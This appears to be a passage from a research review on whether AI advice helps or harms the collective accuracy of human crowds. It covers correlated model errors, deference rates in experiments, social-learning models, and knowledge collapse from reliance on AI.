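Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, the highest figure for models from different companies. Pairs ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro reports an effective number of 1.3 for the three models, but the formula gives 1.2. The questions came from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0.

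This way of measuring errors adds a correlation unrelated to how the models reason. If two forecasters always say 50 percent, both have an error of −0.5 when the answer is "yes" and +0.5 when it is "no", so their errors correlate perfectly. The same is true if one always says 10 percent and the other always says 90 percent, because both errors rise and fall with the same outcome. Two forecasters who knew the true probability of every event would also have perfectly correlated errors.

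Unpredictable outcomes explain only part of the error that the models shared. The Metaculus community had a mean squared error of 0.084 on these questions, while the models' errors ranged from 0.161 to 0.183. With their average biases removed, the models had a shared variance of about 0.125. Unpredictable outcomes can account for roughly 0.084 of that at most, since the community faced the same outcomes. At least about a third of the shared variance therefore reflects mistakes that better-informed forecasters avoided.

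Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 reported for human forecasters. This comparison is less informative than it looks because human correlations also depend on how predictable the outcomes are. In the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, they were between 0.58 and 0.84. A fair test would give people and models the same questions and information, and measure their correlations in the same way.

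### How much switching providers can help

If everyone who relies on one AI switches to another, the crowd still depends on a single source, and its majority answer improves only if the new AI is more accurate. Spreading users across several AIs avoids depending on a single source, but the earlier figures for that case assumed that the AIs make independent errors, which the measurements above rule out.

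A better estimate can start from the latent correlations in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, which averaged about 0.6 between open models from different families. The lower figures from Kohli and *SynthAVE* are consistent with this average because they are on a different scale. For two models that are each right 80 percent of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.37.

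The next table applies that correlation to the worked example and adds a row for models that are more alike. It assumes that the people who defer are split equally among the AIs, and that each AI is as accurate as the one in the original example. The figures show the chance that the majority of a very large crowd is wrong.

| Latent correlation between AIs' errors | One AI | Two AIs | Three AIs | Very many AIs |
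|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 3.9% | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 5.6% | 4.1% | 4.1% |

At a correlation of 0.6, a second provider removes about 60 percent of the majority's errors, because the majority can still be right when only one of the two AIs is. This benefit is larger than effective numbers near 2 might suggest. Adding many more providers has a limited effect, and no number of them brings the error rate below 1.5 percent. One AI that was right 97 percent of the time would do better than two that are each right 90 percent.

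The benefit also depends on how users divide between the AIs. If the larger AI is wrong and the smaller one is right, the majority will be right only if the smaller one has more than about 27 percent of the users who defer, for the same reason as when one AI's answers vary between users. An 80-20 split of these users between two chatbots therefore protects the majority no better than a monopoly does.

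A person can gain by asking two AIs the same question. With two options and a latent correlation of 0.6, two AIs that are each right 90 percent of the time disagree on about 12 percent of questions, and the user can take the disagreement as a sign to look further. When they agree, they are right about 96 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if their errors were independent. Disagreement may be more common in practice. Sasahara and colleagues cite a measurement in which leading models of similar accuracy disagreed on 16 to 38 percent of multiple-choice questions. Asking the same model again is much less likely to reveal a mistake, because the model usually repeats it.

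Switching chatbots may rarely change the verdict on disputed political questions. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, tested the consumer versions of chatbots from three companies, in five configurations. Each configuration scored the long-term effect of 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days before the 2026 US midterm elections. Two configurations gave the same action opposite signs on the same day in only 4.3 percent of comparisons. Repeating the question to the same configuration reversed the sign in less than 1 percent of cases for the Claude models and almost 4 percent for Gemini.

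The chatbots differed more in how strongly they judged. Switching to another chatbot usually moved a score by 0.7 to 0.9 points, more than waiting almost a month did for most of them. All five configurations still gave positive average scores to the actions of the Obama and Biden administrations and negative ones to those of both Trump administrations. Such scores depend partly on values and have no answer key, so the agreement could reflect shared knowledge or a shared slant, and a user could not tell which by asking a second chatbot.

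## What experiments show about crowds that use AI advice

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, but a crowd shares those mistakes only if people adopt them. Most experiments on AI advice measure whether each person becomes more accurate, but a crowd can fail to improve even when its members do. A few experiments also report group accuracy, and their results conflict.

### Groups that lost and groups that gained

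Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) found in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* that AI advice made individuals more accurate and their answers more alike. It also reduced "unique human knowledge", the paper's term for what people know that the AI does not. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups with AI advice were "far less effective" than groups without it.

In the worked example with a deference rate of 0.3, individuals also did better while the crowd did worse. Fügener and colleagues suggest personalizing the advice, which worked well for both individuals and groups in their study.

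*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite when medical trainees diagnosed lung cancer. At a Chinese teaching hospital, 336 trainees classified 30 CT scans as benign or malignant. The AI, a specialized image classifier rather than a chatbot, classified 25 of them correctly. It outlined the suspicious nodule, estimated its probability of being malignant and listed seven of its features. One group of trainees had this help while studying ten practice cases, another while diagnosing the 30 scans, a third at both stages and a fourth at neither. The researchers then formed every possible panel of three from each group and counted how often the panel's majority was right.

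| When trainees had AI help | Average trainee | Majority of three | Majority of three if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| During training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| During diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| At both stages | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Without AI, pooling three of the trainees' diagnoses added less than 3 percentage points to accuracy, about a third of what it would have added if their errors had been independent. With AI help during diagnosis, pooling added 7 points out of a possible 9. The trainees' errors were closer to independent when they all consulted the same AI.

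This could happen because trainees working alone tended to misread the same scans. For each mistake a trainee made, He and colleagues counted how many of the other 83 trainees in the same group had also made it. The average was 47 without AI and 26 with AI help during diagnosis. Some of that drop is automatic, since people who make fewer mistakes have fewer to share. But if the errors had been spread evenly over the scans, the averages would have been about 27 and 20, so the excess over an even spread fell from about 20 to about 6. Like the public in the 100-question example, these trainees already shared many errors that an AI could correct.

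The trainees were right 77 percent of the time when the AI was right and 67 percent of the time when it was wrong, so they did not follow it blindly. Because 67 percent is well above half, a majority vote of a much larger panel might also have corrected many of the AI's errors. However, the 67 percent is an average over only five scans, and some of those may have misled most trainees.

Several features of the experiment favored a good result. In the deference model, panels of three are small enough to gain from AI advice even when a large crowd would lose accuracy. The trainees could see the scan throughout, knew that the AI could be wrong, and competed for prizes for the most accurate 3 percent. Someone who asks a chatbot when a film clip was shot usually has much less to check the answer against.

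AI help during training had a less favorable effect on independence. It made both the trainees, when they later worked alone, and their panels more accurate. But the gap between the panels and the independence benchmark widened from 5.1 to 6.4 points. Learning from the same annotated cases may have led the trainees to make the same mistakes.

In a second experiment with 240 other trainees, one group had AI help on the first 15 scans and none on the last 15. On the last 15, its members were right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 77.8 percent for trainees who had never had AI help. Panels of three from this group were right 93.2 percent of the time, compared with 82.1 percent for panels of trainees who had never had help, and their gap from the benchmark was half as large. The trainees had apparently learned something from using the AI that each of them could later apply on their own.

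A group can also gain when the AI supplies evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), 264 people rated items on which an AI's confidence was low, after seeing the AI's search results and the evidence it had selected. Individual ratings were right 75.1 percent of the time and majorities 84.5 percent, so the raters' errors still differed enough for pooling to help. When the AI's own ratings were used for the remaining items, overall accuracy was 91.3 percent, compared with 89.3 percent when the majorities came from unassisted raters.

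### A good and a biased forecasting assistant

Forecasting experiments can test what happens to a crowd's numerical estimates. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked people to forecast six quantities that would be known about five weeks later, including a stock index, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. The final sample was 991 people, divided at random into three groups:

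- One group had an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, with instructions to follow the methods of unusually accurate human forecasters.
- Another had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before.
- The control group had a weaker model with instructions to give no forecasts, which makes it a rough test of withholding a verdict.

When asked directly for forecasts, the biased assistant overestimated the answer to all six questions, by 13 to 471 percent. The good assistant was closer to the truth on every question but was still off by about half on two.

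Schoenegger and colleagues divided each error by the standard deviation in the control group to average across questions with different units. They used the median forecast to represent the crowd. The main analysis did not show the drop in crowd accuracy that they had expected from AI help. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly affected the results, so they also ran an exploratory analysis without it.

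| Error (lower is better) | Good assistant | Biased assistant | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Median forecast, all six questions | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Individuals, without the Bitcoin question | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Median forecast, without the Bitcoin question | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

On all six questions, the crowd with the biased assistant did best. Judging from the averages, its median error on the Bitcoin question alone was about 1.1, compared with about 2.6 in each of the other two groups. Many people seem to have confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin, and gave answers that were far too low. The median forecast was about 100,000 times higher with the biased assistant, possibly because fewer of its users made that mistake.

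Without that question, the biased assistant still made individuals more accurate (an error of 0.47, compared with 0.67 in the control group) but the crowd less accurate (0.28, compared with 0.15), as in the earlier example where everyone moved halfway to an AI estimate of 80. The good assistant made both individuals and the crowd more accurate.

This evidence is weak, however, because Schoenegger and colleagues chose to leave out the Bitcoin question after seeing the data, and with only five questions left, one more unusual question could change the result again. They conclude that there is "no clear picture" of the effect on crowds. Their description of the method is also ambiguous, and may mean that they took the median of people's errors rather than the error of the median forecast. The median of people's errors measures a typical person's accuracy rather than the crowd's, because errors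 on opposite sides of the truth do not cancel.

The experiment took place in November 2023, and current models are far more capable than GPT-4 Turbo, so the size of these effects is a poor guide to what would happen now. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether a crowd would do better with no assistant.

### Did ChatGPT change a real forecasting crowd?

Spiro studied the effect of AI advice outside the laboratory, on the forecasting site Metaculus, where anyone could start consulting a chatbot after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. The study tested whether the community's forecasts moved towards those that language models gave for the same questions. For 179 yes-or-no questions that were open both before and after the launch, Spiro compared the community's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after the start of February 2023.

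The community's forecast did move towards the AI's, with a correlation of 0.20. But as news arrives, a good crowd moves towards the eventual outcome, and a good model's forecast usually lies in the same direction. Once Spiro controlled for movement towards the outcome, the community had moved only 2.3 percent of the remaining distance to the AI's forecast, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

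A result like this can mean that there was no effect or that the study was too small to find one. If the true effect were 2.3 percent, a study of this size would detect it only 23 percent of the time. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough to detect it reliably, but the study's margin of error implies that detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 1,300.

The study's 95 percent confidence interval for the effect runs from −2.7 to +7.3 percent, so the community probably moved no more than about 7 percent of the way to the AI's forecast. For an AI forecast 30 percentage points away, that would be a shift of about 2 points. A moderate effect would have shown up, but a slight one could easily have gone unnoticed.

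Even this limit applies only to the first two months after ChatGPT's launch, and to forecasters who were much more accurate than the models and so had little reason to defer to them. The community forecast is also a median, which a few people copying an AI would barely change. Spiro got the AI forecasts by querying models in 2025 that nobody could have consulted in early 2023. The study therefore measures the influence of ChatGPT's actual answers only to the extent that they were similar to those forecasts.

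Spiro also tested whether people's errors had come to resemble the AI's, reasoning that forecasters who copied an AI would overestimate the same kinds of events. Spiro sorted questions into five topics and calculated how far the models and the community overestimated the chance of "yes" in each. The correlation between the two patterns fell from 0.87 before ChatGPT to −0.28 afterwards, the opposite of what copying would produce.

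Each correlation rests on only five points, one per topic. A standard 95 percent interval around 0.87 runs from just below zero to 0.99, and one around −0.28 runs from −0.93 to 0.80. These intervals overlap so much that the apparent change could easily be chance, and Spiro's test found no significant change. Without the technology questions, the correlation before ChatGPT falls from 0.87 to about 0.55. Some of the later averages are also very uncertain, such as the one for health, which covers six questions.

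Spiro concludes that the models learned existing human biases from their training data. This is plausible, and it would mean that AI often confirmed the mistakes of people who consulted it. However, human and model errors could also resemble each other partly because both are measured against the same outcomes, as can happen with the errors of two models.

### How often people adopt an AI's answer

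People often agree with an AI without deferring to it, so the closest measure of the deference rate is how often people who first disagree with an AI switch to its answer.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found that, across ten datasets, people switched to the AI's answer in 34 percent of cases when it was right and in 20 percent when it was wrong. If 20 percent of a large crowd defers to a wrong AI, the majority vote can still be right, provided people judging alone are right more than 62.5 percent of the time.

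Conversation can produce much higher rates of switching. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discuss five of them with an advisor. In the first experiment, the advisor was GPT-4.5, told to argue as persuasively as possible for an assigned answer. The 123 students knew that the advisor might be wrong. On the last question, it always argued against the student's first answer, and 79 percent of the students switched.

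The students were no better at resisting false answers than true ones. They switched 82 percent of the time when the advisor argued for a false answer and 76 percent when it argued for a true one, a difference that could be due to chance. Each student had been very unsure about the last question, so some would have switched anyway, about 40 percent by Jones and colleagues' estimate.

People could learn to distrust a bad advisor if they found out the correct answer after each conversation. With this feedback, people across the series of experiments adopted the answers of a consistently helpful AI 67 percent of the time and those of a consistently unhelpful one 21 percent of the time. Without it, they adopted the helpful AI's answers 38 percent of the time and the unhelpful AI's 48 percent. People rarely get prompt feedback in political disputes. Someone who accepts a wrong figure for the size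 of a demonstration may never learn that it was wrong, and so may have no reason to trust the source less next time.

These rates do not mean that the AI overturned an accurate majority, because on average there was not one in the first experiment, where people answered only 49 percent of the questions correctly by themselves. But people switched more readily when they were less confident, which suggests that deference is highest on hard questions, where majorities are often narrow and the threshold is low.

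People also defer to AI when it makes no attempt to persuade them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Newer models answered many of these questions correctly, so the experiments measure how people respond to bad advice, not how often current AI gives it.

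When participants could choose whether to ask the AI, they did so on about 4.5 to 5.4 of the six questions. Among participants not paid for accuracy, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5 percent without AI to 9.2 percent with it. The deference model puts the share of correct answers at (1 − d)p when the AI is wrong, so this drop implies a deference rate, d, of about 67 percent. The implied rate fell to about 46 percent when participants earned ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one.

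The next table shows the competence that a very large crowd would need on a yes-or-no question for its majority to be right even when the AI's verdict is wrong, assuming that people defer to wrong verdicts at these rates.

| Setting | Deference rate | Competence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI advice in ten datasets (Berger and colleagues) | 20% | 0.63 |
| Persuasive, consistently unhelpful AI, with feedback (Jones and colleagues) | 21% | 0.63 |
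| The same without feedback (Jones and colleagues) | 48% | 0.96 |
| Film questions with payment for accuracy (Marcoccia and colleagues) | about 46% | 0.93 |
| Film questions without payment (Marcoccia and colleagues) | about 67% | Impossible |

The range is wide because people's willingness to defer depends on how they get the advice, what they already know and what they stand to lose. In the first two rows, the majority of a reasonably well-informed crowd would still be right when the AI is wrong. In the other rows, almost everyone would have to know the answer, and once half of all people defer, no level of competence is enough.

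The deference model also leaves out people who decline to answer. In one of the film experiments, without payment, 32 percent of responses were "I don't know" or equivalent, 28 percent were right and 40 percent were wrong. With the AI available, 2 percent declined, 11 percent were right and 87 percent were wrong. When people who would otherwise have declined give the AI's answer instead, they can add many votes to the same mistake.

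When AIs agree, people may defer to them even more. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people advice from one, three or five AI advisors, each right 70 percent of the time. People were more accurate with three advisors than with one, but five brought no further improvement. People relied too much on the advisors when they largely agreed, but a single dissenting advisor reduced the pressure to conform. Someone who checks a wrong answer with a second chatbot may therefore trust the answer more if the second chatbot makes the same mistake.

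None of these experiments reports a separate deference rate for disputed political facts. Jones and colleagues note that comparable persuasion studies, including some on political issues, tend to shift people's agreement by about 10 percentage points. This is an average change in opinion, not a deference rate of 10 percent. People with strong political loyalties might resist an AI that contradicts them but readily accept one that supports their side.

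The effect of a laboratory deference rate on a whole population also depends on how many people receive the AI's answer. Suppose that the 13 percent of US adults who told Pew they get news from chatbots all received the same wrong verdict. If 20 percent of them deferred to it, that would be less than 3 percent of the public. If 67 percent did, it would be about 9 percent, roughly enough to tip a majority when people judging alone are right 55 percent of the time. If they are right 60 percent of the time, one sixth of the public would have to defer to tip the majority. For that to happen, a quarter of the public would need to receive the wrong answer if 67 percent of recipients deferred, or five sixths if 20 percent did.

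Search engines now often display an AI's answer above their results, so people can receive one without opening a chatbot. In the last of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, the AI's advice appeared automatically. When participants were not paid for accuracy, 7 percent of their answers were right with the advice and 27 percent without it.

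## When people also learn from each other and the AI learns from them

In most of the experiments above, people received AI advice on a question, revised their answer and moved on. In ordinary life, someone who gets a crowd estimate from a chatbot may repeat it to friends, who may post it, and the posts may end up in the data that train the chatbot's next version. This repetition could amplify a small error, or the error could shrink as better-informed people pass on what they know.

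### Averaging the views of others

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a model of repeated influence. Everyone starts with an estimate. In each round, people replace their estimate with a weighted average of it and the estimates of the people they listen to, using the same weights every time. If everyone can hear from everyone else, directly or through others, the estimates normally converge on a single number, the *consensus*. Three people who start at 10, 16 and 16 and give all three estimates equal weight agree on 14 after one round.

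When the weights are unequal, the consensus is still an average of the first estimates, but some estimates count for more. A person's *influence* is the weight of their first estimate in the consensus. It depends on how much other people listen to that person and on how influential those people are.

In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) worked out when this procedure leads a very large crowd to the truth. They assume that the first estimates are independent and correct on average. The errors then cancel if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows. If one person keeps an influence of 0.1, a tenth of that person's first error stays in the consensus no matter how many others join.

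A crowd can still be accurate when some of its members are very popular. If attention is mutual and everyone weighs their contacts equally, a person's influence is proportional to their number of contacts, so even someone with thousands has a negligible share of the total in a large enough society. The crowd fails when a group of limited size receives at least some minimum share of everyone else's attention, directly or through intermediaries. Golub and Jackson call such a group *prominent*.

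A source that everyone consults is a prominent group with one member. Suppose each person in a large crowd gives a weight of w to the source and spreads the rest evenly over the crowd, while the source gives a weight of v to the crowd's average and the rest to its own previous view. The source's influence on the consensus is then w/(w + v), however large the crowd is. If both weights are 0.1, the consensus lies midway between the source's first estimate and the average of everybody else's. If the source gives the crowd no weight (v = 0), everyone ends up with the source's answer. With w still at 0.1, the crowd's average moves a tenth of the remaining distance each round, so it has covered 65 percent of the distance after ten rounds and 99 percent after 44.

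Dividing the public among three AIs doesn't meet Golub and Jackson's condition either, because three is still a small group that everyone listens to. The division helps only to the extent that the three make different errors.

People in DeGroot's model are naive because they keep counting views they have already taken into account. Someone who remembered that their estimate already included the chatbot's answer would stop after one revision. Real people probably fall in between. Golub and Jackson cite an experiment with three-person networks in which participants updated fairly well in some circumstances but had trouble with repeated observations and with indirect information of uncertain origin. The same difficulty arises when a chatbot's figure reaches someone a second time through a friend who doesn't mention where it came from.

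The model also gives everyone an initial estimate, but many people have no view on a news story until they hear about it. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents*, by Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, extends the model to include people who start with no view. A source's influence is then roughly proportional to the number of uninformed people who first hear about a matter through it. On this account, a chatbot would gain the most influence on topics its users know least about.

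### Experiments with repeated influence

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reported an experiment with 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12. Each group answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders in 2006, and each student estimated every answer five times. Between rounds, students saw the group's average on two questions, everyone's estimates on two, and nothing about the others' estimates on the remaining two. They earned money for estimates close to the truth, so they gained nothing by conforming.

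When participants saw other people's estimates, their own became much less diverse, but the crowd's error did not fall significantly. As the estimates bunched together, the truth ended up closer to the edge of their range, so an observer had to include about one more estimate on each side of the middle to enclose it. The participants still became more confident.

The word "undermine" in the title is stronger than these results justify. By the diversity prediction theorem, if diversity falls and the crowd's squared error stays the same, the average individual must have become more accurate, and a reanalysis by Farrell in 2011 confirmed this. The crowd's error even fell slightly in groups that saw the average, probably because of how the first guesses were distributed. Most were too low, but a few were enormous. For Switzerland's population density, which is 184 people per square kilometre,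 the median first guess was 130 and the mean was 2,644. Averages like that pulled the low guesses up, towards the truth. (To limit the effect of huge guesses, Lorenz and colleagues measured the crowd's answer by the geometric mean, which was 132 for this question.)

Becker, Brackbill and Centola replied in 2017 with a larger experiment that controlled who saw whose estimates. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, describes it in detail and argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement in the crowd. The new one had 1,360 participants, recruited online. Groups of 40 estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar, and revised their estimates twice. Before each revision, participants in the network groups saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to. There were three kinds of group:

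- In 13 *decentralized* networks, everyone had the same number of connections.
- In 13 *centralized* networks, one person, chosen at random, had far more connections than the others.
- Eight control groups revised without seeing anyone else's estimates.

In the decentralized networks, the standard deviation of the estimates fell by 43 percent, much as in Zurich, but the crowd became more accurate. Error fell by 10 percent for the group's mean, 12 percent for its median, and 23 percent for the average individual. In the control groups, individual error fell by only 3 percent and the group's accuracy did not change significantly. The mean improved because people with large first errors revised more than people with small ones, which moved the group towards the more accurate people's estimates. People with larger errors revised more even after Becker adjusted for how far each person's first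 estimate was from the average they saw.

Diversity fell almost as much in the centralized networks, by 42 percent, but their accuracy did not reliably improve. The groups followed the central person, and the difference between that person's first estimate and the group's mean correlated at 0.92 with the change in the mean. Accuracy improved when the central estimate pulled the group towards the truth and worsened when it pulled the group away.

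An AI that everyone consults is in a similar central position, but it may know much more than the people consulting it, whereas Becker's central people knew no more than anyone else. The experiment therefore shows how a centralized crowd takes on the errors of its centre, but not how large those errors would be with an AI there. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), a modelling study, concludes that there is no general answer to whether social influence helps, because it depends on how diverse and accurate the crowd is to begin with.

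### An AI that learns from the people it advises

In these experiments the central source was a person with an estimate of their own. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI to DeGroot's model that has no information except what people believe. It averages their beliefs using *training weights*, which reflect how strongly each person or group is represented in its data. When people next revise their beliefs, they give some weight to the AI's output, called their *reliance*. A refresh parameter, here written s, sets how much of the AI's old output survives each update:

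AI's next output = s × present output + (1 − s) × weighted average of present beliefs

A high s therefore means that the AI refreshes slowly.

Suppose the same three people have estimates of 10, 16 and 16, and the AI's training weights are 0.6 for the first person and 0.2 for each of the others. Reliance and s are both 0.5. In the first round, the people average their estimates and all reach 14, while the AI produces 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 16 + 0.2 × 16 = 12.4. In the second round, each person moves halfway from 14 to 12.4, which gives 13.2. The AI moves halfway from 12.4 to 14, which also gives 13.2, and nothing changes after that.

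The consensus is 13.2 instead of 14 because the first person's influence has risen from 33 to 47 percent. In this example, the AI only changes how much each person's signal counts. It adds no false information, and with equal training weights the consensus would still be 14. If the three signals are equally reliable, 14 is the best available estimate, though not necessarily the truth. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues measure the harm as the distance from that benchmark.

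The example also can't illustrate the paper's main result, which is about the speed of updating. In this example, a slower refresh would make the consensus worse, about 12.7 at s = 0.9, because the AI's lopsided first output would last longer.

The result on speed is about a society divided into a majority and a minority, in which people mostly listen to their own group. Members of the majority have more contacts, so their group has more influence than its share of the population would justify. Suppose the majority is two thirds of the population and people are ten times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. By the paper's formulas, the majority has 78 percent of the influence before anyone uses the AI. Training weights that favoured the minority might correct this, but whoever chooses them will not know exactly how segregated the society is or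 how much each group relies on the AI.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues therefore look for training weights that bring the consensus closer to the benchmark across a wide range of segregation levels and for every combination of reliance. They prove that a range of weights works when s is above a threshold, but essentially none do below it, where the AI refreshes quickly. A fast AI keeps learning from current beliefs, which the social network and the AI's own earlier output have already distorted, and passes the distortion back to the public. It may still help in a particular society, but no choice of weights ensures that it helps in all of them.

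When the majority makes up two thirds of people, an AI that gives it more than 80 percent of the training weight always makes the consensus worse, regardless of speed, and the damage grows with segregation. An AI that gives most of the weight to the minority helps at moderate levels of segregation if people rely on it only a little. At low levels it overcorrects, and at high levels the two groups have too little contact to counterbalance it.

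A separate result compares one global aggregator with several local ones. There are two topics, and each group has first-hand information about only one of them, as doctors might about local health and factory managers about local jobs. The local aggregator for each topic learns only from the group that knows about it, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Local aggregators improve learning on both topics compared with having none. Replacing them with a single global aggregator worsens learning on at least one topic, because the global aggregator uses the same training weights for both. For example, giving more weight to the doctors improves its answers about health but worsens its answers about jobs.

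This argument depends on the global AI being unable to weigh sources by topic. A real AI could learn to give more weight to doctors on health and managers on jobs, and would then avoid the conflict while still serving everyone. The theoretical model also treats people who know nothing about a topic as if they believed its value was zero, which makes pooling everyone's beliefs look worse than it would if the uninformed stayed silent.

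### When AI text becomes training data

An AI can also learn directly from its own output. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained successive generations of small models on mixtures of fresh human text and the previous generation's output. A simple word-frequency model trained only on its own output lost four fifths of its rare words in twelve generations. With 30 percent fresh text, it kept about three quarters of them.

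Le also tested facts that change. A small language model learned where 2,000 fictional people lived. Each generation built on the one before, and 30 percent of the training text was again fresh. When nobody moved, the model named the right city for 65 percent of people, compared with 55 percent for a similar series trained only on fresh text. When 40 percent of people moved between generations, its accuracy fell to 28 percent, and for 21 percent of people it named a city where they used to live. The series trained only on fresh text stayed at about 53 percent accuracy and gave outdated answers for at most 3 percent of people.

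These models were tiny by current standards and could not look anything up, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's chatbots. But the experiment shows how recycled text can turn facts that were once true into common errors, because people who ask such a model where somebody lives will tend to get the same outdated address.

### When good advice reduces what people find out

All these models take people's own knowledge as given, but people may come to know less as they rely on AI. Choosing investments, for example, takes both general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, and knowledge of one's own circumstances, such as when one will need the money. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) assumes that people acquire both kinds through the same effort and that each kind makes the other more useful. In the model, each person's effort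 also adds a little to a shared stock of general knowledge, but people ignore this benefit to others when deciding how hard to try.

An AI that gives accurate personal recommendations gives people less reason to make the effort to learn for themselves. Everyone makes better decisions today, but less new knowledge enters the shared stock, which needs constant renewal because the world keeps changing. As the stock shrinks, learning becomes less rewarding, and people put even less effort into it. If they cut their effort sharply enough in response and the AI is accurate enough, the shared stock eventually vanishes, even though the personal advice remains good. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar call this *knowledge collapse*.

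Greater accuracy can therefore leave people worse off in the long run. The paper proposes suppressing the recommendations entirely for a time, so that knowledge can recover, and then capping their accuracy. In the model, better ways of pooling what people know always help.

Such a decline would also make deference to the AI more dangerous, because the less accurate people are on their own, the fewer of them have to follow a wrong AI for the majority to be wrong.

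In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) object that the outcome depends on how sharply people cut their effort, which nobody has measured. The size of the cut probably differs between occupations. Doctors and lawyers have licences and reputations to protect and face legal liability, so they may go on learning even when an AI could answer for them.

The most relevant evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. The number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. This fits the theory, but Kallel and El Louadi point out that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't count it. People may also have spent the time they saved on harder problems. It would be strong evidence against the theory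 if public contributions stayed steady in fields with heavy AI use after researchers had accounted for the shift to private channels.

Another objection is that AI can produce general knowledge itself. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, whose predicted protein structures are available to all biologists, and add that an assistant can help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar partly anticipate this objection. In an extension of their model, AI generates some useful data without human effort, and general knowledge then falls to a low level instead of zero. That level depends on how much AI contributes. AI already contributes substantially in some sciences, but it may contribute much less when somebody has to go and observe the facts, such as what happened at a local demonstration.

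The people in the model are all alike and make decisions for a single period. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, the scholar Hollis Robbins argues that this leaves out older experts who teach and correct others for reasons unrelated to the advice they could get from an AI. Even a few such people would keep adding to the shared stock of knowledge, so it could not fall to zero. Evolutionary anthropologists have argued that grandmothers play a similar role in human societies.

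Robbins is right that a steady source of knowledge keeps knowledge from falling to zero, as the model's own extension also implies, but it doesn't guarantee a high level of knowledge. If today's beginners learn less because an AI answers for them, fewer will become the experts who teach the next generation.

### Copying pays only while others still learn

*Rogers' paradox*, a puzzle from anthropology, also bears on how far knowledge can decline. In 1988 Alan Rogers modelled a population in a changing environment, where people could either work out the best way to behave for themselves or copy someone else with less effort. Copiers do better at first, because most of the people they might copy have worked it out for themselves. As copying spreads, people increasingly copy other copiers, whose behaviour may be out of date. Copying stops spreading when copiers do no better than people who learn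 for themselves, and by then the population is no better off than if nobody had been able to copy.

In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) added an AI to a simulation of this kind. At each step the AI matched the population average, and people could copy it without penalty. Average fitness, which combines how well adapted people are with whether they survive, stayed at 0.58, the same as when people could only learn alone.

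Le applies the same reasoning to people and successive versions of an AI. In one example, a right answer earns 1 point, checking for yourself deducts 0.3 and asking the AI deducts nothing. People who check for themselves are always right, so they end up with 0.7 points. If the AI is right more than 70 percent of the time, more people ask it instead of checking, and its next version learns from more outdated text. If it is right less often, people go back to checking. Its accuracy therefore settles at 70 percent. When 5 percent of facts change between versions, about 12 percent of people must keep checking to hold accuracy at that level. That share rises to about 18 percent if the AI itself writes 30 percent of the training text.

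In this model the average person ends up no worse off, but the majority becomes less accurate. Suppose the AI always gives the most common answer in its training text, so everyone who asks gets the same answer. If people write all of that text, Le's simulations imply that about a third of people must keep finding out facts for themselves. The other two thirds ask the AI and share all its errors. Without the AI, everyone would have found out for themselves and the majority would always have been right, but with it the majority is right about only 70 percent of facts. Each person who asks saves enough effort to make up for being wrong more often, and nobody takes the majority's accuracy into account.

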